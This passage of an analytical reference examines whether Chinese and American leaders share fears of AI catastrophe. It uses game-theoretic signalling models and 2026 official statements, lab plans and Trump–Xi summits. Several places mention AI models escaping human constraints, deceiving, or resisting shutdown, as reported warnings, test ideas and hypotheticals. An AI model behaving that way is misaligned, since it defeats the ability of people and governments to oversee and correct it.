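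Chen published a second essay, entirely about AI, on 13 September. The first two columns below follow the summary in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The last column is this reference's interpretation.

| Risk | Chen's examples | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spreading deepfakes and rumours | Control information |
| Cyberattack | American models that find software flaws in bulk | Catch up |
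| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users giving sensitive data to foreign AI products | Build Chinese products |
| Technological monopoly | Blacklists and export controls | Catch up |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, misuse of data, unclear liability | Regulate use |
| Warfare | AI in the conflict with Iran | Keep pace |

Four of the six risks give China a reason to develop AI faster. According to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, and he did not propose slowing down. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that he did not mention human extinction either.

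An intelligence minister can be expected to write about enemies, so his silence on extinction is weak evidence of Xi's views. But his ministry is powerful, whereas the Chinese institutions most worried about advanced AI have little power. In Lee's account, the security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, favour control, while the ministries responsible for industry and planning favour speed. The industry and planning ministries are carrying out the "AI+" programme, which aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but Lee judges that such researchers have far less institutional authority. She also finds little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

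The division is imperfect, since the Cyberspace Administration also oversaw the frameworks that describe loss of control. Official statements are also harder to interpret in translation because, as Lee notes, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises "AI safety" may have the Party's security in mind.

### Why fear of disorder doesn't slow a race

American and Chinese leaders may therefore differ more in what they fear about AI than in how much they fear it. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argues that the Party worries most about keeping political control. The American executives who called for pacing were worried about systems that nobody could control. A government can be very afraid that AI will weaken its political control and still have no reason to hold back from developing it.

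The RAND example shows why. Two states might each expect AI to do 40 points of harm if they race. The first fears loss of control and thinks mutual restraint would avoid all of it. The second expects 35 of its 40 points to come from forged videos, rumours and hacking, which it thinks today's AI can already cause, however fast development goes. It attributes only the remaining 5 to racing.

| Outcome | Fears loss of control | Fears disorder |
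|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 | 25 |
| It races alone | 36 | 36 |
| Both race | 20 | 20 |
| It restrains alone | 4 | 4 |

The two columns differ only in the value of mutual restraint. The first state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so it is in a stag hunt. The second would lose the 35 points even under mutual restraint, so it prefers racing alone and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The model's *c* excludes those points because it includes only the harm that racing adds. Chen's fear of American hacking tools makes matters worse because it is a reason not to be left behind.

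Fear of disorder could still slow China down if its leaders came to believe that racing itself caused disorder, for example by putting millions of people out of work too quickly. A state that raced would suffer this harm whatever its rival did, so the harm would act like the penalty discussed earlier. If the harm exceeded 11 points, the second state would be in a stag hunt, and if it exceeded 16, that state would hold back regardless of its rival. The AI+ targets suggest that Beijing currently expects rapid adoption to bring growth.

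The two fears could also merge. A party determined to control information, companies and the army has a particular reason to fear an AI that obeys nobody. Lee asks whose control Xi means by "human control", but a power-seeking AI would threaten the Party's control along with everyone else's. If the security services became convinced of this danger, they could act on it with an authority that China's safety researchers lack.

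### "Fearmongering"

The foreign ministry issued its rebuff after Amodei called for pacing. According to Lee, state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

Chinese media had already reported the warnings. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a Global Times report of 10 September that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, an American executive asked for cooperation on a plan that he said would preserve America's lead. Some of the hostility was therefore probably aimed at the plan and the people behind it, which makes it better evidence of distrust than of Chinese views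 on AI risk.

But many people in China seem to find the danger remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. A government that confident in its own powers would consider a catastrophe unlikely, even if it agreed with Amodei about how bad one would be.

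That faith is hard to justify for models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, are public. Several leading Chinese companies publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy abroad, where the Chinese police cannot switch it off. ChinaTalk makes a similar point in an imagined account of a powerful Chinese model whose developer, after releasing the weights, can only wait to see what happens.

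### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

Two months after the rebuff, *Qiushi* published a warning much like the American ones. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI, Qing Yuan (2026) begins a list of cross-border dangers with faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an AI rapidly improving itself in an *intelligence explosion* could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

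Qing Yuan describes a machine with the wrong goals, which would be dangerous even if no hostile forces were involved. Chen's list contains nothing like this. In the RAND model, Qing Yuan's fear belongs in *c*, because the harm would come from developing AI itself.

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants better tools for detecting risks, early-warning systems, safety red lines and help for developing countries, while leaving industry room to experiment. The essay does not call for slowing down or limiting the training of powerful models. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for damaging trust with export controls and exclusive clubs, and recommends starting cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

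Starting small is a reasonable way to build trust, but it would reveal little about either side's willingness to restrain itself, because a state could be willing to share flood warnings whether it was in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his assessment and gives reasons for caution. Some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

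The translation matters less than it seems, because a burst of intelligence that threatened human survival would also be alarming. The doubt about policy is harder to answer. Regulators' experts had already mentioned human survival, so the main change is that such language now appears in a journal meant to guide Party officials. The journal probably printed the warning deliberately, since its website repeated it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Officials who share the fear may now find it easier to say so. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, and the rest is compatible with existing policy.

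Only two months earlier, Sheehan had described a different outlook in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He said that Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, whereas China's leaders judge each piece of evidence without that conclusion in mind, and that Xi saw AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Qing Yuan's sentence suggests that at least some people who write for the Party now take the American story about AGI seriously.

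### What the laboratories expect

The leaders of Chinese AI labs talk openly about AGI. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting at which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, appeared devoted to building it. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told his staff in July about a "Touch High" plan for AGI research. Zimubang's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities: long tasks, autonomous groups of agents, models that train themselves completely, and safety governance. Zhipu had money to put into the plan, having just raised more than HK$31 billion, which it intends to spend by the end of 2027.

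*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is now a common subject too. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report titled "The Last AI Built by Humans", in which researchers from leading universities and technology companies set out five stages towards self-improvement. In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reports that Tang considers self-improvement a critical route to AGI but also sees new risks for human oversight.

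Self-improvement is also how researchers usually expect AI to go from human-level ability to superintelligence. Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* offers a possible reason. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to develop through robots and experience of the physical world, partly because China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and a strong manufacturing industry. That route would probably be slower than a software explosion and leave more time to notice trouble. In August, two columnists also argued in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* that many obstacles lie between AGI and superintelligence.

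If this impression is right, a government advised by such people could assign a high value to the racing gain *g* and a low value to *c*, because AGI without superintelligence would still be a great prize but would be easier to control. The evidence is mixed. Zimubang explains Zhipu's safety work by saying that AI which surpasses human intelligence will need restraints, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments. A company that wants its models to train themselves may also take superintelligence more seriously than its public statements suggest.

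Some Chinese laboratories may expect others to deal with the danger. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can borrow the Americans' work on safety. That belief would lower their estimate of *c* even if they agreed with the Americans about how dangerous uncontrolled AI would be. Relying on American safety work is risky if American laboratories are neglecting safety to stay ahead.

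Other Chinese writers doubt that the prize is large. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that enormous spending on AI has produced few productivity gains outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A government that agreed with him would assign *g* a low value, and even a modest fear of catastrophe could then be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

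### Sincere, tactical or merely behind?

Beijing was worried that safety talks could slow China down. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, before talks resumed, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China. Beijing's conduct in September also counts against an American sceptic's possible suspicion that China talks about safety in order to slow down the leader. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard gains if a frightened leader holds back alone. Beijing would then have had good reason to praise Amodei and encourage American fears, but it did the opposite.

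China's position behind the United States explains its refusal to join a slowdown better than it explains its leaders' talk about safety. In Roussel's model, the country that is behind has to be much more afraid than the leader before it will join a moratorium. A moderately worried China could therefore reject a slowdown that an equally worried United States would accept, particularly one designed to preserve the American lead.

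The argument that Chinese leaders' talk of AI risk is tactical is more persuasive for statements aimed at foreigners. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, compares the July speech to Xi's appearance at Davos in 2017, when Xi offered himself as a counterweight to American tariffs. Schneider says China turned to economic coercion as soon as security disputes arose with South Korea, Japan and Australia. Xi and Qing Yuan both link safety to older Chinese complaints about countries that define national security too broadly. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li 2026), an official at a Beijing think tank worries that a few technology giants are gaining too much power and presents China as a constructive force. But diplomacy is a poor explanation for a technical scenario that regulators wrote in 2024, or for instructions to Chinese developers on how to stop misbehaving agents.

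Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, thinks there are recent signs of genuine concern among Party leaders. She also expects Beijing to negotiate with its laboratories mostly in private, so limits could exist even if none are public. ChinaTalk's writers disagree about whether the state will keep a Chinese model to itself once one matches Claude Mythos. Zhang puts the chance at 45 percent, while three of her colleagues put it between 10 and 20 percent. Keeping the model back would not clearly show concern about the risk, because a government might also hide a model to use it for hacking.

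China's climate policy suggests a better test of its leaders' concern about AI, which is whether they will make sacrifices to reduce the risk. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders sincerely fear climate change, because they are moving away from coal even though China has plenty of it. A comparable sacrifice on AI would be to stop a leading Chinese laboratory from training its next model because the model might escape, while American laboratories were still training theirs. Chan thinks Chinese leaders will act on AI safety only once they see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

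## The 2026 Trump–Xi meetings as evidence of shared fear

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, and their governments agreed to hold talks about its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Both leaders may have acted out of the same fear of catastrophe, or they may have exchanged courtesies that required no sacrifice and that either would have offered whatever he believed about the risk.

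### What a signal has to cost

In the running example, State 1 expects to lose 40 from catastrophe (its *c*) and does not know whether State 2 also expects to lose 40 or only 5. Suppose State 2 convinces State 1 that it is worried, so State 1 restrains instead of racing. If State 2 really is worried, it restrains too and gets 60 instead of 20, a gain of 40. If it is unworried, it races alone and gets 71 instead of 55, a gain of 16. In the RAND model, the first gain always equals the worried state's *c*, and the second always equals the racing gain *g*.

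State 2 loses no points by giving a speech, so an unworried government would give the same speech as a worried one in the hope of gaining 16 points. State 1 can therefore learn nothing from it. A signal distinguishes a worried government from an unworried one only if State 2 has to give up more than 16 points and less than 40 to send it. If State 2 gives up 25 points, for example, a worried government ends up with 35, which is better than the 20 it gets from a mutual race. An unworried government would end up with 46 instead of the 55 it already expects, so it would not send the signal.

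The width of this window depends on how frightened the worried type is. If that type puts *c* at 17, the signal has to lower the sender's payoff by between 16 and 17, which is almost impossible to arrange. How relaxed the unworried type is makes no difference, because even a government in deadlock, with a *c* of −5, gains 16 from its rival's trust.

When neither state knows whether the other is worried, a signal is worth less because the rival may race anyway. Suppose each sees a 50 percent chance that the other is worried, and both send their signals before either decides whether to race. This halves both gains, so the signal has to reduce the sender's payoff by between 8 and 20.

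### How free talk can help anyway

Baliga and Sjöström reached a more hopeful conclusion about free messages. In their arms race model, a very small chance that a government is the type that always arms can lead every government to arm. But if such governments are rare enough, free messages allow an equilibrium in which an arms race is unlikely.

The earlier example from their model shows how this can happen. The cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a government loses 2 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and it gains a bonus of 0.01 if it alone is armed. Without talk, everyone arms. Now let each government first send either a friendly or an unfriendly message. By this reference's own calculation, the following behaviour is an equilibrium:

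| Cost of arming | Message | What the government then does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Friendly | Arms whatever it hears |
| 0.07 to 0.19 | Unfriendly | Arms unless the rival is unfriendly too |
| Above 0.19 | Friendly | Arms only if the rival is unfriendly |

Both governments stay unarmed in about 68 percent of pairings. If the bonus is only 0.0001, the figure rises to about 96 percent.

The governments in the middle row are nervous. They prefer peace, but most of all they want to avoid being unarmed against an armed rival. An unfriendly message usually leads to an arms race, but it ensures that nobody takes them by surprise. Two unfriendly messages lead to peace, because the most aggressive governments want an unarmed rival and so would never send an unfriendly message.

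A friendly message therefore doesn't prove goodwill. Governments that always arm make up 7 percent of all governments and 8 percent of those that send friendly messages. Talk helps because it separates the governments that send friendly messages from the nervous ones, whose precautions would otherwise spread the arms race to everyone else.

The example with State 1 and State 2 has no nervous middle group. Both types of State 2 want State 1 to restrain and have no reason to sound unfriendly, so State 1 can't tell them apart by what they say. It is also still an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the messages and arm. Pleasant summits could therefore help Washington and Beijing if each already thought the other was very probably worried, but they would help much less if either seriously suspected that the other was determined to race.

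### Proving good intentions and proving fear

*Demonstrating Restraint*, the paper in which Patell and Guest warned that promises may not outlast the officials who make them, asks how the United States could reassure its adversaries. They might attack first if they expected it to use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest sort the possible signals into four kinds, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek:

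| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressive state will pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state will pay too |
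| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its promise | Assets held in escrow | The sum may be tiny beside the prize |

Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs suit this purpose poorly. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from calming its adversaries, because it could also dominate them later, so any burden large enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the peaceful one first. They think reducible costs are more promising, although nobody has much experience with them. They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. An adversary would have to verify both that the known systems would refuse and that no secret ones existed.

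They are more optimistic if the adversary is unsure whether AI will bring dominance at all, because modestly reducing its fear may then be enough to prevent an attack. They recommend combining several measures. They consider private diplomatic assurances cheap talk, but see value in regular meetings, where governments can negotiate stronger commitments and check whether each other's aims have changed.

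In Patell and Guest's paper, the adversary cannot see whether the United States intends to exploit an advantage, whereas in the RAND example, State 1 cannot see whether State 2 fears catastrophe. This difference reverses the result for sunk costs. A worried state gains 40 from its rival's trust and an unworried one only 16, so the worried state will accept a larger sunk cost to earn that trust.

However, this advantage disappears if the unworried state thinks the prize is enormous. Suppose it values winning at 300 and losing at nothing, as in the earlier example based on Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins". It then gains 60 from racing, so it would give up as much as 60 to be trusted, while being trusted is worth only 40 to the worried state. The unworried state would therefore accept any sunk cost that the worried state would, so a sunk cost can't show which state is worried. A signal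 that ties hands might still work, because it makes racing less attractive and doesn't need to reveal what anyone fears.

### Why Gorbachev's cuts were convincing

Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not ask the West for matching cuts. Kydd argues that concessions like this reassured the West because a Soviet leader with aggressive plans would have been unwilling to make them.

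The Soviet cuts may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed, because the economy was in trouble and the cuts saved money. They were still a better signal than simply burning money, because tanks in central Europe were more useful to a government that might invade than to one that would not, so an aggressive government would have given up more by making the same cuts.

Slowing AI development could work in the same way. Suppose any state that delays loses 20 points of advantage, but a mildly worried state, with a *c* of 17, thinks it also gains 5 points of safety. That state accepts the delay because it gives up a net 15 points for trust worth 17. An unworried state refuses, since it would lose 20 points for trust worth only 16. A cash payment could separate the two states only if it were between 16 and 17 points.

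Western governments could count Soviet tanks as they left, but it is much harder to tell whether a state has slowed down an AI project. Even a sincere delay may fail as a signal if the state's rival cannot see it.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI.

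Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the American preparation for the next summit, sounded no more trusting in September, when he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Yet he also worked on a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials shortly before Xi arrived. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during those talks, which were mainly about trade.

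On 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) calls this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the officials' private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

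The summit produced two agreements on AI. One set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and the other set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War but notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

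Neither government treated the dialogue as the start of a joint slowdown. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to keep talking but wanted AI governed mainly through the United Nations, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

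### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his view that new areas of risk management would become necessary as the technology advanced.

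Six days later, and three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

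The leaders met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into its definition. Yet in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's call for human control. Trump may see no contradiction, since two governments can agree on a few minimum rules without accepting a global regulator.

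Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed more specifically that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

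### Two versions of the same meetings

The American and Chinese governments described these agreements differently:

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | No mention |
| Human control, in Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions | AI in general stays under human control |

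The September entries come from the White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and from the official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel, so the disagreement over names matters little.

The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI risks together, but does not mention guardrails, military decisions or the dialogue. Guangming Online's longer version, under the same title (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention military decisions either.

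Beijing may have thought the point too minor or too obvious for a short summary. But a public pledge constrains a government only if people can hold the government to it. If China later let AI launch an attack, critics could quote Bessent's description of the promise, but not these Chinese accounts. Xi often repeats his own formula publicly, but it is so broad that almost any policy fits it.

The translations also differ. Xi warns of AI's "safety risks" in the version on the Chinese government's website and of its "security risks" in the version on Guangming Online. As Lee noted, the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. An American official trying to learn whether Xi feared runaway AI or foreign hackers would get a different impression from each version.

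It is unclear whether the two sides have held another session of the dialogue since September. On 24 November the Chinese news organization Caixin still described the next session as due that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the Shenzhen summit. If so, the two sides kept to their timetable, but two presidents discussing AI among many other subjects would be a poor substitute for a meeting of experts.

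### What each side could learn

None of these steps is a costly signal that only a worried government would send.

| Step | Kind of evidence | What the rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's calls for human control | Cheap talk | Very little, because any leader could make them |
| Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Cheap talk | He is unworried, or he is bargaining |
| Dialogue | Neither, so far | The other side is willing to talk |
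| Incident channel | Neither, until someone uses it | The other side wants to avoid a misunderstanding |
| Humans in military decisions | Cheap talk | The other side may fear an accidental war |
| American chip restrictions | Costly, but not a sign of fear | America values its lead |

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is worried. He also thinks a worried Xi would be 99 percent likely to call for human control, and an unworried Xi 90 percent likely. Xi's speech then raises the official's estimate only to 32 percent. If the official, like State 1, needs 40 percent to favour restraint, he still favours racing.

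Trump's statement is harder to interpret because states have reasons to misrepresent how worried they are. A state gains by looking worried when it wants its rival to hold back, and by looking unworried when it is bargaining over a treaty. A worried president who hoped to trade restraint for tariff concessions might therefore have written the same post as an unworried one.

The second half of Trump's post, a claim about what Beijing wanted, may be more revealing. He made it a few hours before Xi called for human control. If Trump believed the claim, he had a reason to race even if he was worried himself. If Xi was worried, the post showed him that Trump either did not know this or preferred not to admit it. That sign of mistrust could make Xi less willing to hold back.

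The claim had some basis. China's foreign ministry had dismissed the American companies' warnings the same month, and Xi has never publicly offered to slow development. The phrases "human control" and "exactly where it is" are compatible if Xi thinks people already control AI well enough.

The chip restrictions are the most expensive step in the table because American companies lose sales. Western governments could see that Gorbachev's tank withdrawals made an invasion harder, but Beijing could explain the chip restrictions in several ways. America would want to stay ahead if it were unworried about AI and wanted to win, but also if it were worried and distrusted China, perhaps to gain time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The restrictions show that Washington is not counting on Chinese restraint, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. Bessent also said that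 China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Beijing is apparently willing to give up computing power now to avoid depending on its rival later.

### Shared fear or tactical courtesy?

The main evidence for a shared fear is that the two governments moved toward cooperation between May and November. In May the leaders signed nothing. By September they had a dialogue and an incident channel, and in November Bessent discussed exchanging test methods. Trump resisted guardrails in September but apparently accepted some minimum ones two months later. Several analysts told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries, though they disagreed about how likely it was.

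Some Chinese participants also seem to want the talks to cover loss of control. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that they ran out of time in September and hoped to discuss specifics in November. The post proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A government interested only in appearances would have little need for deadlines and penalties, although an account like this can make proposals that the government never adopts.

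The meetings may reflect courtesy rather than shared fear, because both leaders had plenty of other reasons to get along. The first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, and a tariff truce still awaited a decision at the leaders' fourth meeting, due in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing to talk about AI gave both leaders an achievement to announce without limiting any laboratory. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug alongside unresolved disputes about chips. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition,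 which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

A narrower shared fear explains the record better than either of these readings. Both governments seem to worry that an AI incident could cause a crisis between them, for example if an escaped American system attacked Chinese networks and Beijing thought the attack was deliberate. Bessent's phrase about preventing a misunderstanding fits this fear, as does the promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions. Two states would want such arrangements even in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, because neither gains from a war that nobody intended. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades. Beijing and Washington would therefore have made these agreements whether or not they also feared a broader AI catastrophe.

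### Acts that would reveal more

The incident channel could become a costly signal if governments used it to report their own failures. A country that told its rival how one of its models had escaped control would reveal weaknesses, embarrass a leading company and perhaps disclose how advanced the model was. Suppose the American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a worried China would share a full report of such an incident, and a 10 percent chance that an unworried China would. A single report would raise his estimate of the probability that China is worried from 30 to 68 percent, far more than repeated speeches about human control would.

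The reports would have to contain evidence, such as the system's logs, because a laggard might otherwise exaggerate an incident to frighten the leader into holding back alone. Logs that American engineers could examine would be harder to fake than a summary. They could also change both governments' estimates, since each would learn about the technology as well as about its rival.

Joint evaluations would also help with both. American and Chinese experts could run the same tests for deception, escape and resistance to shutdown on both countries' most advanced models. American experts can already download many Chinese models, but Chinese experts can't download the leading American ones, so the United States would have to make the larger concession. The tests might also show that China was closer to catching up than Washington thought. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such news can make a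 race more dangerous. A neutral body could limit this risk by reporting only how a model behaved when people tried to control it and keeping its other abilities secret.

Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If shared requirements sometimes kept a profitable model off the market, they would be evidence of what the governments fear. A government gives up nothing by agreeing to a rule that every model passes easily, so its agreement would not show what it fears.

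Relaxing the chip restrictions would be a large sacrifice for the United States, but it would not show that Washington feared catastrophe, because an unworried government might do the same to please Nvidia or to get a better trade deal. Halting a promising training run because the model had behaved dangerously would be much stronger evidence, since an unworried government would have no reason to accept the lost time. The evidence would be particularly strong if foreign inspectors could confirm that the chips had stopped training the model.

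A government that took such a step alone would risk wasting it on an unworried rival. It could reduce the risk by taking the step in stages. Suppose a state has to give up 20 points to convince its rival that it is worried. Each state could give up 5 points at a time and continue only if the other did the same. A worried state that met an unworried one would then lose 5 points instead of 20. An unworried state could not gain by copying the early stages, as long as its rival waited for all four before showing restraint.
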